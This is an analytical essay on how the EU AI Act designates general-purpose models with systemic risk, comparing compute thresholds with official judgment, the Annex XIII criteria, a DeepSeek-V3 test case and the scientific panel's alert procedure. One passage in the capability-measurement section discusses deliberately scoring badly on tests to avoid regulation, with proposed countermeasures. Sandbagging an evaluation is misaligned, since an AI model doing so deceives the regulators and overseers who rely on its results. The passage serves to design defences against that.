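# Designating AI models by judgment rather than by numeric threshold: expert alerts, official discretion and the record from financial regulation

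## Why rules with numeric thresholds leave room for judgment

Designation is an official decision that places a named firm or product in a legal category with extra obligations. Financial regulators use it for banks and other companies whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can designate an AI model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

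An authority can place firms or models in a stricter category by using a numeric threshold, a measured value above which the category applies or the law presumes that it does, or by having officials judge each case. Banking supervisors start with a score for each large international bank, and the EU starts with the amount of computation used to train a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer). Officials in both regimes may then depart from the result the number gives.

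### What a number offers a regulator

Training compute, the total of those arithmetic steps, does not directly measure danger, but it is practical to use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists four advantages. Compute correlates with what a model can do, developers know the figure before they release the model, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks spending, so the burden falls on the firms with the most money.

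Training compute is also easy to estimate. For a language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) active at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter for the forward pass through the model and about four for the backward pass, which corrects errors. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. Both figures are well over the EU's threshold. A second method, which starts from the hardware and how long it ran, usually agrees with the first to within a factor of two, so the choice of method matters only for models fairly near the threshold.

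According to *Recital 112*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute up front. A company can therefore know its legal position under a numeric threshold before it spends the money. A count of operations also gives a firm's lawyers little to argue about and officials little room to spare a favoured company.

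A threshold that is hard to bend can still be avoided. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose findings *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes, identified four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers questions (inference) instead of when it learns. None of the regimes compared in *Beyond Training* attaches any obligation to inference compute.

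Even an honestly reported compute figure can mislead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, gives three long-standing objections to relying on it: models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, and the figure doesn't reflect how widely people use the model. The report recommends using compute, if at all, as a low-effort first filter for finding companies that may deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* similarly calls the threshold a useful pre-screen.

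The EU's legislators seem to have agreed that a numeric threshold leaves room for judgment. *Recital 111* describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and calls for an "initial" threshold, which the Commission should adjust over time. It adds that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after its release, when other companies start to work with it. A figure fixed before training cannot capture what is learned at that stage, which is the best reason in the text for also letting the Commission decide individual cases.

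### The two errors and what they cost

Any method of sorting can produce missed designations, which leave dangerous firms or models outside the stricter category, and wrongful designations, which bring harmless ones in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same two errors in AI audits as false negatives (dangerous systems that auditors check too weakly or not at all) and false positives (audits out of proportion to the real risk), and notes that different groups will tolerate different amounts of each.

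A compute threshold misses models that should be designated when a developer gets strong abilities out of little compute, or when a modest model reaches a great many users. It wrongly captures others when it stays fixed while the field advances. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, because they expected the current one to cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their 2025 forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP, at dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests how little a legislator can know in advance about how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Moving the threshold does not reduce both errors at once, since raising it exempts dangerous models along with harmless ones.

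Officials who rely on judgment make mistakes for other reasons. They may miss a dangerous model because they lack information or staff, or because they want to avoid a dispute with its developer. They may designate a harmless one because the evidence is thin and designating it seems safer, or because a rival has complained loudly.

Whether judgment is worth adding to a threshold depends on how often the judgment is wrong and how serious each kind of error is. In a hypothetical case, 5 of the 105 models below a threshold are as dangerous as the models above it, and the other 100 are harmless. Experts review all 105 and flag 4 of the dangerous models and, wrongly, 5 of the harmless ones. The authority designates every model they flag.

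The review reduces missed designations from 5 to 1 but increases wrongful ones from 0 to 5. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed designation does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a wrongful one. This means the review can be worthwhile even though 5 of the experts' 9 flags are mistaken.

The break-even figure moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Case | Missed designations avoided | Wrongful designations added | M must exceed |
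|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 5 | 1.25 W |
| Experts flag only the clearest cases | 2 | 1 | 0.5 W |
| Experts work from poor evidence | 3 | 15 | 5 W |
| Only 1 dangerous model among 101, experts as accurate as in the example | 0.8 on average | 5 | 6.25 W |
| No review; the authority lowers the threshold to take in all 105 | 5 | 100 | 20 W |

A review with a higher break-even figure can still be the better one. The experts in the first example catch two more dangerous models than experts who flag only the clearest cases, but they also wrongly designate four more models. Their review is better if M is more than twice W.

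The last row shows the effect of a common proposal to lower the threshold and leave out the experts. The lower threshold catches the one dangerous model that the review missed, but it adds 95 wrongful designations. It is better than the review only if a missed designation does more than 95 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Erben and colleagues make a similar qualitative argument that a drastic cut in the threshold would subject too much of the market to oversight and still fail to identify the frontier models reliably.

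Reviews cost money too. If examining one model costs a tenth of W, examining 105 models adds 10.5W, and M must exceed about 3.9W instead of 1.25W. If staff could first set aside 80 plainly harmless models at almost no cost, the experts would examine only 25, and M would have to exceed only about 1.9W. A cheap first filter would therefore be worth using even if it measured danger poorly.

M is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the extra obligations would have prevented, which may be a small part of the harm the model does. If those obligations would cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth, M is a tenth of the expected loss. Someone who thinks AI disasters are likely but the legal duties are weak could reasonably doubt that designating more models is worthwhile.

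### Rules against discretion

The arithmetic above treats the 105 models as a fixed population, but developers decide how to train and release a model partly by guessing what the regulator will do. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that when people act on such guesses, a policymaker who makes the best possible choice at every moment can still get a worse result than one bound by a rule.

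In their flood plain example, society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once the houses exist, the best remaining choice is to pay for dams and levees. People build because they expect this, and the government pays. A law against building would have avoided the expense. Patents raise a similar problem. After someone has made an invention, the efficient policy is to refuse a patent and let everyone use it, but inventors who expect that refusal will not invest.

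The model has two periods. People make a decision x₁ in the first period, partly in view of the policy π₂ that they expect in the second. By the second period, x₁ is already fixed, so a policymaker who chooses π₂ afresh ignores its effect on x₁, whereas the best overall plan counts that effect. The two policies coincide only if the expected policy does not influence people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions do not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott stress that this policymaker is neither short-sighted nor ignorant of how policy works. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2004), which the two economists shared, treated this problem of time consistency as the article's key insight.

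In designation, the space just below the threshold is like the flood plain. Suppose a developer releases a strong model just below the threshold and thousands of businesses come to depend on it. Designating the model might then disrupt all of them, and leaving it alone may be the better choice at that point. Developers who expect this have a reason to build just below the threshold and grow quickly. The patent example suggests the opposite danger. Once a company has spent its money on a model, officials can add duties without losing that investment, but the next company may decide not to invest.

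Both problems are reasons for an authority to commit itself in advance, but it need not commit to a single number. Kydland and Prescott recommend comparing policy rules by how well they perform over time, and a rule in their sense can respond to circumstances. An authority could bind itself to designate any model that meets published criteria, within a deadline, and to explain any refusal. Whether that counts as a rule depends on whether anyone can hold the authority to it. A fixed number also involves discretion, because the field changes so fast that someone must keep revising the number, and each revision requires a new judgment.

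*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the information costs of rules and standards, which it distinguishes by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, gets its content afterwards, when an official or a judge applies it to what someone did. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and to predict. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar, since the cost of writing them is spread over many cases, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

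Frontier AI models look like the rare and varied cases that suit judgment, at least if regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced, as Erben and colleagues advise. If hundreds of models come into question each year, the case for a rule gets stronger. Kaplow also separates the question of when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule that covers too much or too little may just be too crude, and legislators can respond with a more detailed one, such as a rule that combines compute with test scores and numbers of users. They cannot write rules in advance for dangers that nobody has yet thought of, and on Kaplow's reasoning those are the cases to leave to judgment. The drawback is that companies can act strategically, because a firm knows its own compliance costs and the official who must decide what is reasonable does not.

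### Four forms of judgment

Designation rules can let officials use judgment to raise or lower the result of a numeric score, as supervisors of global banks may do. The original score remains on file, so anyone who can see it can tell how far the officials departed from it and ask why.

Some designations rest wholly on judgment, with no numeric threshold to decide the outcome. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators, decides this way whether to place a nonbank company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The authority has to build a case for each company from scratch. If it does nothing, the company stays undesignated, even if it should have been designated.

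Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can warn the Commission about a model's risks, but only the Commission can designate the model. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 independent members, who serve for two years. Experts who can only warn cannot wrongly designate a model themselves, but they also cannot prevent a missed designation if officials disregard them.

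The remaining form of discretion is forbearance, the supervisors' term for an authority's choice not to use a power it has grounds to use. Forbearance is sometimes sensible, but it often leaves no document and nothing for a court to review. It can also undo good work by the experts. In the example of the 105 models, suppose officials drop two of the four correct flags because those models belong to the most powerful companies, and act on all the others. The authority then avoids two missed designations instead of four but still makes five wrongful ones, so the break-even figure doubles to 2.5.

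## How the European Commission can designate an AI model below the compute threshold

The European Commission has been able to designate models that the compute threshold misses since August 2025, when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Article 51 defines the category of models subject to stricter rules, Article 52 sets the procedure, and Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation. All three leave the Commission considerable discretion.

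### What Article 51 requires

A model belongs in the stricter category if it has "high-impact capabilities", established with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). It also belongs there if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but it presumes nothing about models below that figure. A model trained with half as much compute that performs as well as the best in the world therefore already counts as a model with systemic risk, without a Commission decision, and its provider must report it. This is hard to enforce because the Act defines high-impact capabilities only as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Article 51 names no tests or pass mark.

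A Commission decision removes that doubt. It can also cover models that are not at the frontier but have as much effect by other means. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, lists reach, scalability and scaffolding as examples. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts at a task.

The Act is less clear about what the model has to be equivalent to. Article 51 refers back to the capability test, and so to the most advanced models at the time. Recital 111, as the European Commission reproduces it, refers instead to models "captured by the set threshold". The gap between these two groups widens each year that the threshold stays the same. Under the recital's wording, a small model could qualify by matching a large one from 2023, while under the article's wording it would have to match this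 year's best. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind, so the article's comparison should prevail. However, the article requires an equivalent "impact", and the capability test contains no measure of impact. Nor does the Act say how to weigh the number of users against the level of ability.

### From notification to designation

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities, so a provider presumably gains little by showing that few people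 use it. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission may designate the model once it learns of it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission may also designate models not previously known to meet the requirements.

The Commission may also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative (ex officio) or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. Nobody else can start this procedure. Competitors, national authorities and researchers can write to the Commission, but Article 52 gives them no right to an answer.

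Article 52 gives a provider below the threshold fewer safeguards than one above it. A provider above the threshold can argue its case at the outset, but Article 52 does not require the Commission to warn or hear a provider before designating its model under Annex XIII. General EU law fills part of this gap. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to hear anyone whom an individual measure would harm and to give reasons for their decisions. A provider can also challenge a designation in the EU courts.

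After a designation, the provider may ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A claim that the Commission misread the original evidence is not a new reason, so the provider has to make that claim in court. The Commission must take a valid request into account but need not reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

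| Step | Who acts | Time limit in Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a model with high-impact capabilities | Provider | Within two weeks |
| Rule on the provider's arguments against classification | Commission | None |
| Designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert | Commission | None |
| Ask for a reassessment | Provider | Not before six months have passed |
| Respond to that request | Commission | None |
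| Publish the list of models with systemic risk and keep it current | Commission | None |

The time limits apply only to providers. The Commission can leave an alert unanswered indefinitely without breaching Article 52. Designations also have no expiry date, which is strange because the Act defines the category by the most advanced models of the moment, and every designated model will eventually fall behind.

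Designation brings the same duties as classification by compute. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Open-source developers also lose the Act's exemption from drawing up technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on their models, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The European Commission adds that they may need to assess and reduce the risks before release, since safeguards are harder to apply afterwards. A designation below the threshold will often come after release, because a model's reach is unknown until people use it. By then anyone can download the parameters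 of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot protect them from theft.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

Springflod's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces the list from the EU's Official Journal. The Commission must take all seven criteria into account.

The first item on the list is the number of parameters. A developer can count them exactly, but the count is a poor guide to a model's ability. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters process each token, and the Annex does not specify whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones.

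The next criterion is the quality or size of the training data. Quality has no agreed unit of measurement. Developers can easily measure size in tokens but may not want to disclose it.

The Annex also includes training compute, which helps the Commission assess models that fall just short of the threshold. It may use estimated cost, training time or energy consumption where it lacks a direct figure. Recital 111 requires the Commission to count all computation used to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

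The fourth criterion covers the kinds of input a model accepts and output it produces, such as biological sequences. Anyone can establish what these are. The Annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind, but Article 51 sets a single threshold for all of them.

The fifth criterion is how the model performs on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. Researchers can test most of these, but the results depend heavily on which tests they choose.

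The sixth criterion is a high impact on the EU's internal market because of the model's reach. The Commission must presume such an impact once the model "has been made available to" at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. On a literal reading, the businesses don't have to use the model, so one that a large cloud company adds to its catalogue might reach 10,000 businesses on the first day. This presumption is weaker than the one for compute because it settles only one of the seven criteria, whereas passing 10^25 FLOP puts a model in the category unless its provider can show otherwise.

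The last criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no figure. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, sets a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function. The Commission designated the games platform Roblox on the same day, with roughly 46.6 million. However, the Digital Services Act counts the users of a service, while the AI Act regulates models, and a service may use several models or share one with hundreds of other services.

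The Annex assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no minimum number that a model must meet. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". It is therefore debatable whether a model's reach alone could be enough for designation. Recital 111 suggests that it could, since it treats a significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that it could not. The Commission could settle much of this itself, because Article 52 empowers it to specify and update the criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

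### Measuring capability

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. The studies are advice and do not represent the Commission's position. Of the six, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) comes closest to a usable capability test.

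They start with a table of models and their scores on several benchmarks. Their worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH test, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They put each benchmark on a common scale, and then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

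Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the authority chooses as a borderline case. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an illustration.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages so that weak models don't have to go through the full, expensive set of tests. Testing would stop for any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The others would go on to GPQA-diamond and MATH, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would take the more expensive tests, which in the full proposal include software engineering and machine-learning tasks. The percentages are illustrative, and the researchers recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months.

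The method requires few resources, and its rankings are fairly stable. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.91 and 0.93 when any one benchmark was dropped and between 0.80 and 0.88 when two were dropped. But a legal classification depends on which side of a cutoff each model falls, so a stable ranking is not enough. Mistral Large scores 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and a gain of about two percentage points on MMLU-Pro would close the gap. Developers' ordinary choices about how to run a test can change a result by that much.

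The example also contains errors that would matter in a real case. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model, ranks third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, implausibly has a higher MATH result than OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers filled in a few missing entries statistically and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. Their single score also captures only 69% of the variation among the models, so two models with equal scores may be good at different things.

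A provider might try to score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to ban training on the test questions, to let the regulator use hidden tests, and to let the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator gets much better performance by the same procedure. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. That seems a reasonable expectation for firms that compete on published results, but less so for a firm that wants to stay out of the category and can show customers its model's quality in other ways.

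### Measuring reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article that a model wrote, because counting such readers would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

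The study focuses on gradual harms. A model with a political or cultural bias may barely influence any one user, but the effect adds up over millions of conversations, even if the model isn't advanced. The study concludes that reach alone cannot plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its milder harms are "almost certainly materialising right now".

The proposal requires every company that offers models to many users to report monthly counts for each model. The counts would cover registered users who send more than a certain number of requests, unregistered visitors identified by internet address, and customers who connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface). An API customer may be a single developer or a company with a million users, so the company that runs the final product would also report its users to avoid undercounting. The authority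 would then add up the counts for each model.

Röttger and colleagues reject two easier ways to estimate how many people in the EU use a model. Downloads, social media mentions and search volumes measure popularity, not the number of users. Surveys don't work because people often know which product they use but not which model it runs on.

The study doesn't set any cut-offs because the data needed to choose them don't exist yet. Röttger and colleagues propose starting with several months of reporting and setting the cut-offs afterwards. They expect a plausible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They suggest that reach might count towards systemic risk only once a model has millions of users. That figure is much higher than the Annex's 10,000 business users, but the two are hard to compare because one business may have thousands of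 employees.

They also leave open whether the AI Act allows anyone to demand these reports, which is the proposal's weakest point. The study uses "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, but in the Act the provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The developer of an open-weight model cannot count the people who use copies on other companies' servers, and those companies may have no obligations to the Commission under the rules for general-purpose models.

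### A test case: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, in December 2024. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, training took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

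This estimate relies on the company's own figures and covers only the main training run. The Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. These would have to use twice as much compute as the main run to take the model past 10^25. That is unlikely for a model of its generation, but only DeepSeek could rule it out.

The results that Hobbhahn and colleagues collected in early 2025 make an awkward comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about twelve times as much compute:

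| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH, hardest level | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Not disclosed | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

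The compute threshold puts Llama in the stricter category and leaves DeepSeek-V3 out. With GPT-4o as the reference model, the capability test includes DeepSeek-V3 and excludes Llama, which would not even pass the 40% cut-off on GPQA-diamond.

The other criteria in Annex XIII do not settle the matter:

| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | Towards designation on the total, away from it on the active count |
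| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens, close to Llama's | Towards |
| Compute or cost | A third of the threshold; about $5.6 million for the main run by DeepSeek's account, against the Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros at 10^25 FLOP | Away |
| Inputs and outputs | Text only | Away, weakly |
| Benchmarks | Above GPT-4o, well below o1-preview | Depends on the reference model |
| Business users in the EU | No public count; several cloud companies host the model | Probably towards, on a literal reading |
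| Registered end-users | No public EU count | Unknown |

Designating DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025 would have been defensible, and so would not designating it. I would put most weight on the benchmarks, because they measure ability more directly than parameters, data and compute do. But the benchmark result depends on which reference model the authority chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 was already well behind the preview version of o1.

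The rules began to apply in August 2025, about eight months after the release of DeepSeek-V3, and by then the model was probably no longer at the frontier. If the Commission had been able to designate models earlier, it would have had a few months to gather evidence, hear the company and decide. It would also have had to work out what the designation covered, since DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 within weeks. The Commission does not count different stages in a model's development as separate models, but there is still plenty of room to argue about where one model ends and the next begins.

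### The record up to October 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. That version includes the amendments made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified other parts of the Act, and shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52.

The Commission appears not to have designated any model below the threshold, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. Its online guide to Article 52 links to the 2025 guidelines but not to any list or decision. This doesn't prove that none exists, particularly as the duty to publish is subject to the protection of trade secrets. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which models the Commission treats as having systemic risk, or whether it has considered designating one below the threshold and decided against it.

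There are also still few procedural rules. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reported that procedural rules for general-purpose models were among the Commission's priorities for 2026, which suggests that officials thought the existing ones were not enough. The AI Office began using its investigatory powers in August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such requests can produce evidence for a designation, but the power to make them is separate from the power to designate.

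### Should the Commission use the power?

The best reason for the Commission to use its power to designate models below the threshold is that developers can plan around a number, and lowering the number would also catch many harmless models. Developers would gain less by stopping just short of 10^25 floating-point operations if they expected the Commission to designate their models anyway, but they will give little weight to a power that it never uses.

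The argument for designating widely used models is that they are already causing harm. If Röttger and colleagues are right about bias, a mediocre model with tens of millions of users may do more damage today than a highly capable one with very few. The compute threshold doesn't take the number of users into account.

The main objection to designating models below the threshold is that companies would find the decision hard to predict. A company can calculate its compute in advance, but not how the Commission will weigh the Annex's seven criteria, which have no set weights, or how its model will compare with the most advanced models at release. The Commission has so much discretion that if it had designated DeepSeek-V3, the company could have suspected that its nationality was the deciding factor, and officials would have found little in the Annex to prove otherwise.

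Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that designating on reach has other drawbacks. It would burden more companies, might draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities, and could make the law more contentious where people regard bias as a political question. It would also require a second kind of expertise, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can comply, and found that its four main risk types all concerned frontier capabilities. They thought most of the duties were general enough to cover bias as well, but a provider designated for its reach would still have to work out what a good bias evaluation looks like.

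The Commission could answer much of the objection about predictability without giving up the power. Through delegated acts, it could publish a capability test with a reference model and a date for the next revision, so that developers could check their own position before release. It would still need some hidden tests and some freedom to act on dangers the published test misses. Capability is a better starting point than reach, because a rough test for it already exists and the duties fit the risk. Designation based on reach would have to wait for user counts, which no one is yet clearly obliged to provide.

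## How the scientific panel's qualified alerts work

The European Commission can designate only models it knows about, and a provider whose model is below the compute threshold may see no reason to report it. The AI Act therefore lets the scientific panel bring such models to the AI Office's attention with a qualified alert. Article 68 of the Act creates the panel, and Article 90 defines the alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure.

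Besides issuing alerts, the panel advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, helps develop ways of testing them, and supports national authorities that ask for help, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Officials usually decide when this other work begins, but members can start an alert themselves.

### From a suspicion to a vote

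Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the more strictly regulated category. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, because the panel doesn't have to show that the risk is real, only that it warrants investigation.

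Suppose three panel members notice an open-weight model, trained with half the threshold compute, that does as well as the best models on tests of science and hacking. The implementing regulation lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative at any time. With the support of three members, the chair may also ask the panel's secretariat to organise a hearing with companies, researchers or anyone else who has evidence. The Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions.

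An alert can be short. Under Article 90, it must give a point of contact at the provider, a description of the facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. It doesn't have to include an estimate of training compute or an assessment against the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

The members then vote. An alert needs a simple majority of all the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, so abstaining or not voting has the same effect as voting against. If only 40 members vote, more than three-quarters of them must be in favour. The implementing regulation justifies this rule by the possible consequences for the provider.

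### What the AI Office does with an alert

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92, or ask the provider to take measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.

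Before it launches a measure, the office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

The two-week limit only partly makes up for the missing deadline in Article 52, because it applies to the decision whether to investigate. The implementing regulation does not list designation as an outcome of that decision. If the panel's evidence left nothing to investigate, a literal reading would require the AI Office to close the alert. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would have no deadline for doing so.

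The two-week period can also run longer, because the office may ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel provides it. Nothing limits the number of requests, and the regulation sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

Some flexibility is reasonable, since few offices could assess a new kind of danger in ten working days. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the AI Office's staff at about 125 in October 2026. Agence Europe's earlier *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* indicates that fewer than a third worked on AI safety. Such an office will probably either close an alert quickly or send the provider a request for information, the easiest measure available. A request would suit the panel well enough, because it keeps the matter open and produces evidence.

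The implementing regulation is much stricter about how the office handles other requests:

| What the AI Office receives | Time to decide | Must it give reasons for refusing? | What it must tell the AI Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national authority's request for the panel's help | Two weeks | Yes | Nothing |
| The panel's request for information from a provider | Two weeks | Yes | Regular reports on requests and decisions |
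| A qualified alert | Two weeks | No | Notice before a measure, but not when it closes an alert |

An alert needs more votes than anything else the panel does for the AI Office, yet the office could close one backed by 40 experts without giving them a reason or informing the member states. The public might not hear of it either. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but this requirement doesn't mention alerts.

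General EU law probably doesn't entitle the panel to reasons when an alert is closed, because the duty to give reasons in the Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly protects people whom a decision affects, and the panel is an adviser. The panel does have informal ways to ask for them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the panel's leaders took part in the AI Board's meeting of 18 November, where they could presumably ask about a closed alert.

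A duty to explain could be met with a confidential note of a page or two to the panel and the AI Board, which would take little work. The strongest objection to the duty is that reasons might reveal trade secrets or warn a provider about an investigation. That justifies keeping them out of the press, but panel members have signed confidentiality declarations and can be given them. EU law already imposes a similar duty on those who receive a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board, who must act on it or explain why not.

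### Getting information from a provider

Outside experts can test a released model, but they usually can't see its training compute, internal evaluations or incident logs. The panel can't demand this information from a company itself, so it must ask the AI Office, which may prepare a request for the Commission to send.

The rapporteur for a task can make such a request once at least a third of the panel's members (currently 20 people) have authorised it. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information and is asking for no more than the task requires. The office then weighs the request against the provider's interest in protecting its secrets. If it agrees, it "may" prepare the Commission's decision, so even a justified request does not entitle the rapporteur to the information. The office can also withhold documents that have already arrived if it foresees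 a risk to confidentiality or data security.

Only a rapporteur can use this route, so it depends on officials from the start. Under Article 7 of the implementing regulation, the Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, while Article 15 refers to an appointment by the secretariat. Members who start an alert on their own initiative don't automatically have a rapporteur. Officials who doubted the alert could delay the request by not appointing one, and the regulation sets no deadline for the appointment.

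Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed for a majority would be voting on evidence they had not seen. The restriction makes leaks less likely, but the other members have to trust a summary, and a conscientious expert who can't check a claim may well abstain.

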